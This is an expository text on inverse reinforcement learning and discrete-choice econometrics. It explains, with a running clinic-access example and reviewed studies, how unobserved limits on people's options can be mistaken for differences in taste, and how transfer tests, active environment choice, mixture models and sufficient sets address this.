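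Surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops suggest that people's tastes can be linked to the options they have. The researchers who prepared the data counted driving as an option only for people with a licence and a car in the household, and walking only for distances under four miles. A model in which options influence one another fitted both surveys much better than plain softmax. Once Tomlinson and Ugander added personal characteristics to both models, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, with p-values of 0.08 for work and 0.36 for shopping. They conclude that a link between access and taste is more likely to explain the original advantage, though a p-value of 0.08 does not rule out some influence between options. In hotel bookings on Expedia, the advantage remained after a similar adjustment.

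Two corrections have been proposed. The first is weighting, which gives more influence to people whose option sets are unusual for someone with their characteristics. It requires that these characteristics explain any link between tastes and options, and that everyone has some chance of each option set. The second adds the characteristics to the model of choice, and requires that they explain all the differences in taste. Weighting works badly when people's options depend on access to a car. If the characteristics include car ownership, some people have no chance of being able to drive. If car ownership is left out, the method has to assume that, among people who are otherwise alike, those who buy cars want the same things as those who don't.

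In the clinic records, the car owners who serve as the reference group may be unrepresentative. Suppose half of the district prefers F by two units and the other half is indifferent. Of the people who prefer F, 80% own a car, compared with 20% of the indifferent. Car owners then go to F 80% of the time. A learner that assumes shared tastes infers that everyone prefers F by 1.4 units, and predicts that people without cars would also go to F 80% of the time if they had a bus line. They would actually go 58% of the time, but their past visits were all to N, so the records don't reveal the error. Economists therefore look for events that change access but are unrelated to taste. How closely access and taste are related has to be determined from evidence.

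If everyone can also reach a third clinic, M, the existing records allow a partial check. The learner can compare the odds of choosing M over N among car owners with the same odds among everyone else. A clear difference would be evidence that the groups have different tastes. Equal odds would suggest that the groups have similar tastes between M and N, but they could still differ about F.

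## Predicting choices under new options, and choosing whom to observe

A planner who wants to know how many people would take a new bus to F needs to forecast visits but doesn't need to recover the full reward function. If every reward function that fits the records gives the same forecast, the planner can use any of them.

Suppose, for instance, that the registration example also has two seasons, so that each state combines a clinic with a season, and that flu season tends to last several months. Ana's and Ben's records then leave the reward undetermined, because a bonus of five units for every month of flu changes neither patient's choices. It would not change Carl's choices either. Any reward that fits Ana's and Ben's records therefore correctly predicts how often Carl applies, even though the district never grants his applications.

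### A test for one new environment

Rolland and colleagues turned this idea into a second rank test. Let $A_{12}$ be the matrix of coefficients for two observed demonstrators in an environment with $n$ states, and let $A_{123}$ be the larger matrix that also includes the new environment. Every reward that fits the two demonstrators gives an optimal policy in the new environment exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}A_{12}=\operatorname{rank}A_{123}-n.$$

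Two demonstrators have $2n$ unknown values, of which $2n-\operatorname{rank}A_{12}$ stay free. With a third demonstrator, $3n-\operatorname{rank}A_{123}$ stay free. The condition makes these two numbers equal, so watching someone in the new environment would remove none of the remaining ambiguity.

In the example with two seasons, $n=4$ and the ranks are 6 and 10. The test passes because $10-4=6$, even though two numbers are still free, one for each season. Without seasons, two patients whose applications always succeed give a rank of 2, and adding Carl raises it to 5. The test fails because $5-2=3$, not 2, so the two patients' records do not determine what Carl would do.

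Rolland and colleagues tried the test on a gridworld with wind. Each of the 400 states combines one of 100 cells with one of four wind directions, and the wind pushes the agent one extra cell. The wind direction is drawn at random at each step, with probabilities that differ between demonstrators. The agent cannot control the wind, so no number of demonstrators can reveal the reward up to a constant. The ambiguity fell with each of the first four demonstrators and then stopped falling. With four demonstrators, the learner could predict behaviour under any other mix of winds, and a policy trained on the recovered reward matched the optimal one in a wind it had not seen.

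Rolland and colleagues guess that the number four comes from the four wind directions. The algebra supports this guess, because any set of probabilities for four directions is a weighted combination of four sufficiently different sets. However, the forecasts cover only new winds. All the demonstrators move by the same rules once the wind is given, so their demonstrations leave a shaping potential over the cells undetermined, which could make predictions wrong on a grid with different moves.

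The investment model also passed the test, even though observing two firms had not been enough to identify its reward. Those firms' productivity shocks had volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04, and the learner could still predict a third firm with a volatility of 0.6. Rolland and colleagues also show that when two demonstrators in the same environment differ in patience, the learner can predict behavior at every other discount factor if one action's transition matrix commutes with all the others. Staying at one's clinic is such an action, because a patient who stays and then switches ends up in the same place as one who switches and then stays.

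To run the test, the planner has to know the dynamics of the new environment as well as the old ones. The test covers one specified reform.

### Why no small change is safe in general

In 2023, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied a stronger requirement, that all the rewards that fit a demonstrator produce the same behaviour under every set of dynamics close to the demonstrator's own and every threshold for the limits, including no limit at all. For softmax demonstrators, this holds if and only if the learner knows the reward up to a constant. Any neighbourhood of the original dynamics, however small, contains two environments for which adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same in both. A single demonstrator is therefore never enough if the reward can take any form and there is more than one state.

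Under a cap of 75% on action 2, true gaps of 1.10, 2 and 4 produce the same records. If the cap rises to 90%, these gaps lead to shares of 75%, 88% and 90%, so records from the lower cap alone aren't enough to predict the new share.

This theorem is compatible with the wind experiment because mixes of four winds differ in only three independent numbers, whereas the 2023 theorem allows for every transition probability changing independently. A planner may therefore be able to forecast one particular reform exactly without being able to guarantee exact forecasts for every small reform. But the theorem requires exact agreement, and most planners would accept a forecast that is off by half a percentage point.

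### Measuring how different two environments are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) allow for small errors and replace the rank test with the second principal angle between two environments. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction from one environment's shaping changes and a direction from the other's. It is always zero, because a constant counts as shaping in both. The second is the smallest angle between such directions that are perpendicular to the first pair.

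A large second angle and a small largest angle are both useful, for different purposes. With a second angle of $\theta_2$ and two demonstrators who each fall short of the optimum under the learned reward by at most $\hat\varepsilon$, the bound on the loss in *any* environment is proportional to

$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}.$$

If the learner observes only one demonstrator, the loss from using the learned reward in a second environment stays below a bound that depends on $\hat\varepsilon$ and on $\sin^2\theta_{\max}$, where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest angle between the two environments. The learned reward is safe to use in a second environment when this angle is small.

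The registration example has only two states, so the second angle is also the largest. In the table, the learner has Ana's records and has chosen the false reward with $D_A=0$, so it in effect assumes that everyone will behave like Ana. The last column gives the factor in the two-demonstrator bound if the learner then adds the new patient's records.

| Share of the new patient's applications that succeed | Angle with Ana | True share of months applying at N | Forecast | $1/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ |
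|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3° | 59.9% | 60.4% | 133,000 |
| 50% | 2.7° | 56.1% | 60.4% | 1,800 |
| None | 42° | 26.9% | 60.4% | 7.8 |

Ana's records make it easy to predict the choices of a patient in nearly the same position, and observing that patient would add almost nothing to them. Carl is the most useful patient to observe, because his choices are the hardest to predict.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that the number of demonstrations needed per person to reach a given $\hat\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\hat\varepsilon^2$. Halving a small angle quadruples the bound, so keeping the same guarantee requires an $\hat\varepsilon$ one quarter as large, and therefore 16 times as many demonstrations per person.

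They tested this with two simulated demonstrators in a gridworld, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. The wind affected between 1% and 100% of moves, and each demonstrator supplied between a thousand and a million demonstrations. Stronger winds widened the second angle, brought the learned reward closer to the true one, and improved its performance in two new environments. One had a south wind, and the other had no wind but had the four moves relabelled.

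### Letting the learner choose the environment

If some environments are much more informative than others, a learner should choose them deliberately. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) begins with an experimenter who can impose any dynamics on an agent that always acts optimally and whose reward depends only on the state. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Each round eliminates the half of the states that the agent rejects, until only the best remains. A second tournament finds the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best otherwise. The $\alpha$ at which the agent switches gives the state's value on a scale from worst to best. The experimenter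 finds this $\alpha$ for all states at once by repeatedly halving the range. With 100 states and a precision of one hundredth of the scale, about 21 environments are enough.

Few experimenters have such power, so Amin and Singh also studied a fixed menu of environments. Their greedy rule picks the environment that is sure to rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards. It does about as well as the best possible plan with $n$ environments while using only a logarithmic factor more. They used mazes to show how much error can remain after observing only one environment. In a 10 by 10 grid, one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. From a single maze, the best of many variants of ordinary IRL misjudged at least one cell by more than 5.

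Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the aim to prediction. Their learner acts on a person's behalf in a series of tasks, and the person corrects it whenever it does worse than they would have done. The learner tries to keep these corrections few. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments adaptively, looking for those where the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst. They found in experiments that the resulting rewards transferred better than those learned from randomly chosen environments, but they proved no guarantee.

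### What an environment can still reveal

Villin and colleagues supply guarantees for softmax demonstrators whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. In each round, their learner picks an environment from a finite list and observes $m$ demonstrations there. An information matrix describes what environment $P$ can teach:

$$H_P=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb E\left[A(\tau)A(\tau)^{\top}\right].$$

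For each feature, the vector $A(\tau)$ records how much more of that feature the demonstrator's actions brought along the path $\tau$ than expected from the states they passed through. For a change $v$ in the weights, $v^{\top}H_Pv$ measures how strongly behaviour in $P$ responds. It is zero if $v$ only shapes the reward or affects only states that nobody can reach, and then no amount of data from $P$ can detect the change.

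The learner adds up the matrices of the environments it has used so far to get $H_k$, and scores each candidate by its information gain:

$$g_k(P)=\max_v\frac{v^{\top}H_Pv}{v^{\top}H_kv}.$$

The maximum is over directions that at least one environment on the list provides information about. A high score means that $P$ reveals much about something the learner knows little about. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the current reward in $P$ is at most $g_k(P)$ times a factor that is the same for all environments. The environment with the highest score is therefore also where using the learned reward might cause the largest loss, and the rule is to observe demonstrations there next.

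For one-off choices, option sets replace dynamics and the arithmetic is simple. Westerners choose between F and M, easterners choose between M and N, and each prefers the better clinic by half a unit. One visit supplies $0.622\times0.378=0.235$ units of information about the gap between the two clinics on offer. Suppose the learner has 90 visits from the west and 10 from the east. Another western visit has a gain of 1/90 and another eastern one a gain of 1/10, so under the rule the learner observes the east next. A visit by someone who can reach both F and N would have a slightly smaller gain, 0.093. With the current 100 visits, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between F and N is 1 ± 1.35. Another 80 western visits would narrow it to ± 1.32, while 80 eastern ones would narrow it to ± 0.60.

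The figure of 0.235 comes from the true gaps, which the learner is trying to find. Villin and colleagues therefore start with a warm-up, in which the learner takes the environments in turn until its estimate is good enough to compute reliable scores. With $n$ rounds in total, of which the warm-up uses at most half, and a moderate $m$, the loss in environment $P$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{nm}+g_\perp(P)\,B^2,$$

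up to logarithms. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions that the list informs, $d_\star$ is a similar quantity that also reflects randomness in the dynamics, and $B$ limits the size of the reward.

The first term shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and the length of the list affects only the warm-up. For a learner that cycles through the environments throughout, the corresponding bound has the number of environments in place of $d_U$, so choosing whom to observe has a proven advantage only when the list has more than $d_U$ environments.

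The second term is a bias. The factor $g_\perp(P)$ measures how strongly behaviour in $P$ depends on directions about which no environment on the list provides information. It is zero for every $P$ on the list but can be positive for other environments. Reducing it requires changing the list, since more demonstrations from the same environments leave it unchanged.

### Random environments and mazes

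Villin and colleagues compared the methods on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner had a list of ten environments and received 100 simulated demonstrations. The table gives the worst loss, times 100, over 1,000 environments not on the list. In the "even" lists, all pairs of environments differed about equally. In the "uneven" lists, some environments were much more isolated than others.

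| Method | Even list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Taking turns | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Inferring a reward from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

Choosing whom to observe matters most when the environments are unequal. On the even lists, the active rule spread its choices much as taking turns would, but on the uneven lists it concentrated on environments that resembled many others and on the most isolated one. The last two rows show that with a single source of data, a learned reward can transfer worse than plain imitation.

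The best results came from skipping the warm-up, although the theorem assumes one. The theorem also does not explain the advantage over taking turns. Cao and colleagues calculate that one environment of this size can determine 80 independent numbers in the reward, so $d_U$ was well above ten, the number of environments on the list.

The second test used lists of 100 mazes on a 7 by 7 grid. The demonstrator earned a reward for waiting in any of three goal cells, whose values the learner had to find. Active choice without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking turns did after 100. With a warm-up, it needed about 60 to reach the same level.

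In about a third of the mazes, walls cut the demonstrator off from all three goals, and the active rule often chose these mazes. A demonstrator who can reach a goal heads for it, which reveals little about the cells along the way. A demonstrator who can move around but can't reach any goal takes each action equally often. This shows that the cells within reach are all worth the same, since a softmax demonstrator would linger in any cell worth more. Carl's hopeless applications isolated the cost of the form in a similar way.

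### From environments to people

These results suggest that a survey should add people who face kinds of limits the sample does not yet cover. Villin and colleagues vary only the dynamics, but the advice also applies to budgets. If every driver in a sample is short of fuel money, the most useful person to add is a driver who is short of time instead.

The rule favors people whose limits are unusual but still leave them a choice. Dana, who has no form to fill in, has the most unusual limits of all the patients, but her information matrix is zero, so the rule would never select her.

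The comparison between people and mazes fails because researchers don't assign people's circumstances. Villin and colleagues have in mind a robotics lab that changes the weight of an object, or a driving simulator that changes the state of the road, while the operator's aims stay the same. A researcher who wants records from someone without a car has to find such a person, and gets that person's tastes along with their limits. If tastes and limits are related, the active rule can make matters worse, because it selects people in isolated circumstances and then estimates a direction from their records alone. Suppose the easterners prefer M to N by 1.5 units, while the westerners would prefer it by only 0.5 if they could reach both. The learner's gap between F and N is then one unit too large for the westerners, and the records contain no evidence of the error.

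Very different circumstances can also protect the estimate from differences in taste. When Ben liked F more than Ana did, the learner inferred a reward that resembled neither patient's. If Carl likes F more instead, the learner still recovers Ana's reward exactly, though it is wrong about Carl's taste for F. Carl's applications never succeed, so his liking for F does not affect how often he applies, and the learner infers only how unpleasant the form is from his choices. If he instead found the form twice as unpleasant as Ana does, no shared reward would fit and the learner would detect the mismatch.

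To score a candidate, the learner must know the person's circumstances before observing any choices, and records like the clinic's omit those circumstances. Many surveys also fix their sample in advance. Villin and colleagues tried choosing all the environments beforehand. On the random environments, this worked nearly as well as choosing along the way, but in the mazes it did worse than taking turns.

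A health authority could get closer to the conditions of the maze experiment by lending cars or giving bus passes to people chosen by lottery. The lottery would change what the winners can do, but on average they would still want the same things as the losers.

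## Finding groups that nobody has labelled

The clinic records do not include car ownership, so a researcher who suspects the district contains different groups has to identify them from the visits.

One visit per person is not enough to identify the groups. If 37% of people go to F, half of the district may have no car and the other half may prefer F by one unit, or everyone may have a car and prefer N by 0.55 units.

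Observing a second visit by each person lets us tell the two explanations apart. If half the people have no car, each of the others goes to F twice with probability $0.731^2=0.534$, so 27% of the district goes to F twice. If everyone mildly prefers N, the share is $0.366^2$, or 13%.

| Two visits | Half have no car | Everyone mildly prefers N |
|---|---|---|
| Both to F | 27% | 13% |
| One to each | 20% | 46% |
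| Both to N | 54% | 40% |

A sample of 100 people is usually enough to tell these columns apart. Although repeated choices show that groups exist, they don't show why the groups differ. The records would also match the first column if half of the people in the district had cars but hated F so much that they never went there. A softmax chooser who prefers N by 6 units would still go to F about once in 400 visits, so a year of monthly records from 500 such people would include about 15 visits to F. If there were none, the researcher could rule out a dislike of 6 units but not one of 12, which produces about one visit to F in 160,000.

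Some limits cannot be detected even from repeated choices. Suppose everyone shares a car with a neighbour and can use it in half of the months, at random. Each visit then goes to F with probability 0.366, whatever happened the month before, and 13% of people go there twice. The records look as if everyone mildly prefers N.

### Sorting people with a mixture model

A mixture model extends this reasoning to longer records and more complicated behaviour. It supposes that the population consists of $K$ latent types, which are groups whose membership nobody recorded. Type $k$ makes up a share $\rho_k$ of the population and has the reward $r_k$. Since the learner does not know which type produced person $i$'s record $\xi_i$, it adds up the possibilities:

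$$\log L=\sum_i\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\,P(\xi_i\mid r_k).$$

Maximising this directly is awkward because each person's term involves every type's reward. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between two easier steps. The expectation step holds the shares and rewards fixed and calculates the probability that each person belongs to each type:

$$q_{ik}=\frac{\rho_k\,P(\xi_i\mid r_k)}{\sum_j\rho_j\,P(\xi_i\mid r_j)}.$$

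The maximisation step holds these probabilities fixed. It sets each share $\rho_k$ to the average of $q_{ik}$ over all people and refits each type's reward by ordinary IRL, weighting person $i$'s record by $q_{ik}$ for type $k$. A full round never lowers the likelihood, but the process can stop at a local maximum.

Suppose a learner starts by assuming two types of equal size, one that prefers F by one unit and one that prefers N by two. In the district where half have no car, someone who goes to N twice has a 91% probability of belonging to the second type. The probability is 35% for someone who goes to each clinic once and 3% for someone who goes to F twice. After the maximisation step, the learner estimates that the second type makes up 57% of the district and prefers N by 2.5 units.

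With two visits each, EM's answer depends on its starting values. Two types have three unknowns, a share and two choice probabilities, but the records give only two independent numbers. A district where a quarter of people almost always go to F and the rest go 15% of the time would produce the same records as the district where half have no car. A third visit would distinguish the two districts, since 25% of people would go to F three times in the first and 20% in the second. In general, $K$ types that choose between two options have $2K-1$ unknowns, so each person has to choose at least $2K-1$ times.

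With a year of monthly visits, the sorting is nearly perfect. A car owner has about a one in seven million chance of never going to F, so EM puts the people without cars in a group of their own. The reward that best fits this group's choices is an enormous dislike of F, which is the wrong explanation, because these people can't get to F without a car.

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, derived an EM method that clusters unlabelled demonstrations by their inferred rewards. The researcher has to choose the number of groups, $K$. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, used a Dirichlet process mixture instead, in which a demonstration can join an existing group or start a new one, so the data influence the number of groups. Both methods let rewards differ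 between groups but give every group the same options, so differences in access appear in the results as differences in taste.

Researchers still use this approach on human data. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) applied an EM method to 53 demonstrations by students who chose how to work through problems in a probability tutor. The method predicted students' choices better than the alternatives Islam tested. But good predictions do not show that students in different clusters want different things, because a student who avoids solving problems alone may dislike doing so or may not yet be able to.

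Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, give the groups something in common. Their demonstrations carry a label for each strategy, and the reward behind strategy $i$ is a shared task reward plus a part of its own:

$$R^{(i)}=R^{(0)}+\alpha_i\tilde R^{(i)}.$$

The paper's example is tennis players who all want to win but choose different strategies depending on their own and their opponents' skills. The model records these strategies as preferences, even when the strategies result from skill.

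The formula resembles the apparent reward of a group with a budget, which equals a shared reward minus a penalty specific to the group. But the fitting procedure penalises the distance between each group's reward and the shared one, which pulls the shared reward towards the middle of the groups' rewards. If one group of drivers has enough fuel money and another can pay for F in only half of the months, their apparent gaps are 1 and 0. The gap in the shared reward would tend to fall between these, although the true gap is 1.

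### One reward and several option sets

The opposite model gives everyone the same reward $r$ and each type its own option set $A_k$:

$$P(\xi_i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\,P(\xi_i\mid r,A_k).$$

The probability $P(\xi_i\mid r,A_k)$ is zero if the record contains an option outside $A_k$. A single visit to F therefore proves that the person had access to F at the time.

In the clinic example, one type can reach both clinics and the other only N. Let $c$ be the share without a car and $p$ the probability that a car owner chooses F. Then a share $(1-c)p^2$ of the district goes to F twice, and $2(1-c)p(1-p)$ goes to each clinic once. Dividing the first by the second removes $c$, and the odds of F among car owners are

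$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{2\times0.267}{0.197}\approx2.72.$$

The logarithm is 1, which is the true gap, and $c$ is one half. Two visits each are enough here because the second type has no reward to estimate. The learner has recovered the taste for F and how many people lack a car without any labels, but only by assuming that nobody hates F.

It also assumed that everyone can reach N. Without some such restriction, the model can explain any difference as a difference in access. If the learner chooses each person's option set to make their record as probable as possible, it will infer that someone who went to F twice could reach only F, and that someone who went to N twice could reach only N. It would then conclude that only the people who went to each clinic once had a choice, and that they are indifferent.

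Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, fit a closely related model in which types share a reward but obey different constraints, and the demonstrations are unlabelled. The method learns how often each type takes each action in each state, then assigns each path to the type that makes it most probable. It uses whole paths because different types often behave alike for a while, which makes single steps unreliable. For each type, the method then learns which actions are permitted and trains a policy that obeys those limits. It repeats these steps until the policies reproduce the demonstrations.

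Qiao and colleagues tested the method on grids with two or three types and on pairs of simulated robots with opposite forbidden zones. The trained policies never entered the forbidden zones for two of the four kinds of robot, but for the other two they did so on 25% to 55% of paths, depending on the type. A method that learned one constraint for everybody violated at least one type's limits on 67% to 100% of paths. The method recovered when Qiao and colleagues mislabelled a random fifth of the demonstrations in the first round of training.

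However, the method takes the reward as given, whereas in the clinic example the reward is what the researcher wants to find. It also assumes that differences in behaviour come from constraints. Given the reward of a typical car owner, it would class people who hate F as unable to get there, which is the reverse of the mistake that reward mixtures make. In a test based on motorway traffic, one type of car kept at least 20 metres from the car in front and the other kept at least 40. The longer gap could come from a limit, such as a lorry's brakes, or from a driver's preference for more space.

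### Different tastes under the same limits

People with different tastes can also reveal limits they share. If someone who loves F and someone who is indifferent to it both avoid it, a shared obstacle becomes more plausible. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* treats finding a shared constraint separately from finding a different one for each type.

Lindner and colleagues' solution can be used without knowing anyone's reward. Suppose a few drivers have the same fuel budget but different tastes, and they go to F in between 10% and 50% of months. The budget limits average fuel use, so any blend of their behaviour also stays within it. These blends form the convex hull of the demonstrations, and the method permits only behaviour inside it. The rule is so cautious that it forbids a driver to go to F in 5% of months, even though this uses less fuel than anyone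 in the sample. It also depends on the drivers having the same budget. If a driver with a larger budget joins the sample, the hull expands to include trips that would put the others over budget.

Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to blends of past behaviour may do very badly on a new task. Their method assumes that the learner knows each demonstrator's reward. It trains a policy for each task and searches for one constraint that all the demonstrators obey and that the trained policies would otherwise break. Behaviour that would have earned more than the demonstrator's is probably forbidden, since otherwise the demonstrator would have chosen it. Lindner and colleagues found that there may be no common penalty that explains demonstrators with different rewards, and the method avoids this problem by giving each task its own multiplier.

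Kim and colleagues prove that the constraint can be recovered exactly, up to scale, but only under severe conditions. Their result requires as many distinct demonstrators as there are pairs of a state and an action, which is 180 people on a grid with 36 cells and five actions. Each person must behave optimally and use the limit in full, and no one's behaviour may be a blend of the others'. People with slack in their budgets, who are the best source of information about tastes, therefore help little in locating the limit.

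Kim and colleagues prove that a learner who sees enough randomly drawn tasks will do well on average on new ones. They regard recovering the constraint exactly as too ambitious. In their main test, a simulated four-legged robot crossed a maze towards ten different goals. A constraint learned from one goal contained walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a constraint from each goal and then combining the ten also failed. Fitting one constraint to all ten sets of demonstrations approximately recovered the maze's walls.

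### When neither the tastes nor the limits are known

Shah and colleagues combine a mixture of unknown tastes with an unknown set $C$ of forbidden cells that applies to everyone. Their algorithm, MOCI, gives a path that avoids $C$ the probability

$$P(\xi_i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\,\frac{e^{r_k(\xi_i)}}{Z(C,r_k)}.$$

Here $r_k(\xi_i)$ is the total reward of the path for type $k$, and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{r_k}$ over all permitted paths. The expectation step is the same as before. The maximisation step updates the shares and moves each type's reward weights towards values that reproduce the features of its paths. It then tests every cell that no demonstrator entered, and forbids the one whose removal raises the likelihood most. It repeats this until the gain falls below a threshold.

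Forbidding an unvisited cell removes paths from $Z$, so it can never lower the likelihood of the observed paths. Only the threshold stops the algorithm from forbidding every unvisited cell. A low threshold makes it forbid open ground that people merely disliked, while a high one makes it miss real walls. Shah and colleagues found that errors like the forbidden open ground in their 20-route test became less common with more routes.

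They also ran the algorithm with one type and with two on 50 simulated datasets that contained two types, to check whether the mixture helped.

| | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden cells found | 94% | 96% |
| Share of reported cells that were really forbidden | 86% | 87% |
| Mean squared error of the constraints | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| Log-likelihood per route | −203.73 | −203.70 |

The shared limits hardly depend on how the algorithm groups people, because a cell that both groups avoid is unvisited whatever the grouping. Shah and colleagues report errors of 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods, so the version of MOCI with one type also has most of the advantage over them. The improvement over the first of these methods more likely comes from learning the reward weights, which the older method takes as given, than from the grouping.

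The gain in likelihood from a second type was statistically significant across the 50 datasets, but in any one dataset it was small, about 0.7 over 20 routes. That is much less than standard criteria require to justify a second set of reward weights, so a researcher with a single dataset would have had little reason to prefer two types. This matters because Shah and colleagues require the user to set $K$ in advance, and warn that a wrong value can merge distinct groups or split one group in two.

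### Filling in choices that a person never faced

Sorting people into a few types is crude if tastes vary by degrees. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give every agent a separate reward but assume that the agents' choice patterns are combinations of a few basic ones. The log-odds of all choices form a table with one row per agent and one column for each state and action. If $k$ patterns are enough, the table has rank $k$, and the learner can estimate entries missing from the records.

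Suppose everyone's preference for F is twice as strong for dental work as for check-ups, so one pattern is enough. If a patient appears in the records only for check-ups, with log-odds of 0.5 in favour of F, their log-odds for dental work should be 1, because we can estimate the factor of two from other patients. With several patterns, the agents who visit each state must between them display all the patterns, and adding more agents like those already there doesn't make up for a missing one. Tran and colleagues tested this by deleting the records of the agents who contributed most to one pattern in certain states. The errors grew mainly in that pattern, and by more than when they deleted the same number of records without targeting the pattern.

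The table below gives the correlation between learned and true rewards in states that an agent never visited but others did, with 128 simulated agents.

| Simulation | Shared patterns | Separate fit for each agent | Four clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Finding a way through four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Choosing from recommendations | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

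The method of Tran and colleagues requires data on which agent made each choice, and all the agents face the same environment. The records may omit some states an agent could have visited, but every action is open to everyone. If some people don't go to F because they have no car, the method will treat their absence as a strong dislike of F and apply that dislike to choices they never faced. It might predict, for example, that they would refuse a home visit by F's doctors.

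### Which differences reveal what

Each of these methods learns about one unknown by holding another fixed.

| What differs between people | What the learner must know or assume | What the learner can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting access, unrecorded, with repeated choices | Shared tastes, and which option sets are possible | The shared reward and the size of each group |
| Tastes, known for each person | Shared limits that bind | The limits |
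| Tastes, unknown | Shared limits | The tastes of each group, and limits that are hard to distinguish from unused options |
| Tastes, unknown, with names attached to the records | Shared options and a few common patterns | Each person's tastes in situations they never faced |
| Tastes and access, both unknown | Nothing further | The size of each group and how often it chooses each option |

The last row describes the clinic records. If a bus line opened, F's share of visits could be anywhere from 37% to 73%. It would be 37% if everyone who now stays away hates F, and 73% if they all lack cars and want what car owners want. Counting the district's cars might narrow this range.

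## Estimating tastes when option sets were not recorded

Economists meet the problem of the clinic records in data on shopping, hospital visits and insurance. In 1977 Charles Manski wrote the probability that a person chooses option $j$ as an average over the option sets that the person might have had:

$$P(j)=\sum_{C}P(j\mid C,\theta)\,P(C\mid\gamma).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for tastes and $\gamma$ for whatever determines which option set $C$ a person gets. In the clinic example, F's 37% share of visits could mean that 50% of people have access to F and 73% of those choose it, or that everyone has access and 37% choose it. The researcher has to add information or assumptions to tell which is true.

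### Averaging over option sets or cancelling them out

The direct approach is to estimate both parts of Manski's formula. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, explain that this requires a model of how people's option sets form, and usually some data on that process. It also requires a lot of computation, because $J$ options can form $2^J-1$ different nonempty sets. The economist Michelle Goeree studied personal computers using data on more than 2,100 products. She assumed that a buyer became aware of each computer independently of the others, with a probability that depended on observed characteristics.

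A model like hers gives each person some chance of having every option set, even one that person could not have. In the clinic case, it would give people without cars a small chance of being able to drive to F. Crawford and colleagues show that including option sets a person could not have can bias the estimated tastes.

The alternative avoids modelling which options each person had access to. Daniel McFadden showed in 1978 that a researcher can estimate tastes from any part of a person's true option set, because the softmax odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Leaving out some of the person's options only makes the estimates less precise.

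Crawford and colleagues use the term "sufficient set" for a set of options that certainly lies within a person's true option set. If the person's options stay the same over time, the researcher can use everything they ever chose. If the options can only grow, the researcher uses what the person has chosen so far. If neighbours face the same options, the researcher can combine their choices.

When each record covers a year of monthly clinic visits, a person without a car has the sufficient set {N}, so their record does not affect the estimate. Nearly all car owners have the set {F, N}, and their visits give an estimated gap of 0.97, close to the true value of 1.

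The small error arises because a car owner who happens to visit F in all twelve months has the set {F} and drops out too. This selection is a serious problem in short records. If each person made only two visits, only people who went once to each clinic would remain, and the method would estimate that they have no preference. People who never go to F because they hate it also drop out, so applying the estimate to everyone still requires assuming that tastes are shared.

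Crawford and colleagues ran simulations in which 1,000 people each made ten choices among at most five options. Everyone had the same tastes, and the options' characteristics varied. The table gives the average error in the estimated taste for one characteristic.

| People with missing options | Assuming that everyone had all five | Using everything a person ever chose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.6% |
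| 10% lack one option | 11% | 0.4% |
| 50% lack one option | 36% | 0.7% |
| 30% lack three options | 57% | 0.5% |

Letting tastes vary between people did not solve the problem. When 30% of people lacked one option, a model with varying tastes still underestimated the average taste by 14%. It also estimated that tastes had a standard deviation of 0.53, although everyone's tastes were identical.

### Chocolate bars

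Crawford and colleagues then applied sufficient sets to 130,304 snack purchases by 532 British women between 2009 and 2014. Shops sold more than 100 chocolate products, and few shoppers would have considered them all. For the first estimate, they assumed that each woman considered every product available in the type of shop she was using. For another, they included only products she had already bought since the records began, and for a third, only those she had bought in the previous twelve months.

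| Products assumed to be in the option set | Average effect of price | Average effect of advertising |
|---|---|---|
| All in that type of shop | −1.78 | 0.168 |
| All her past purchases | −0.92 | 0.054 |
| Her purchases in the past year | −0.64 | 0.033 |

Under the first assumption, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to advertising was worth 52 pence per bar to the average woman, when the average bar cost 58 pence. The estimate was 28 pence when option sets were based on purchases from the past year. Advertising can make people notice a bar as well as want it. If we assume they had already noticed every bar, we attribute both effects to wanting it.

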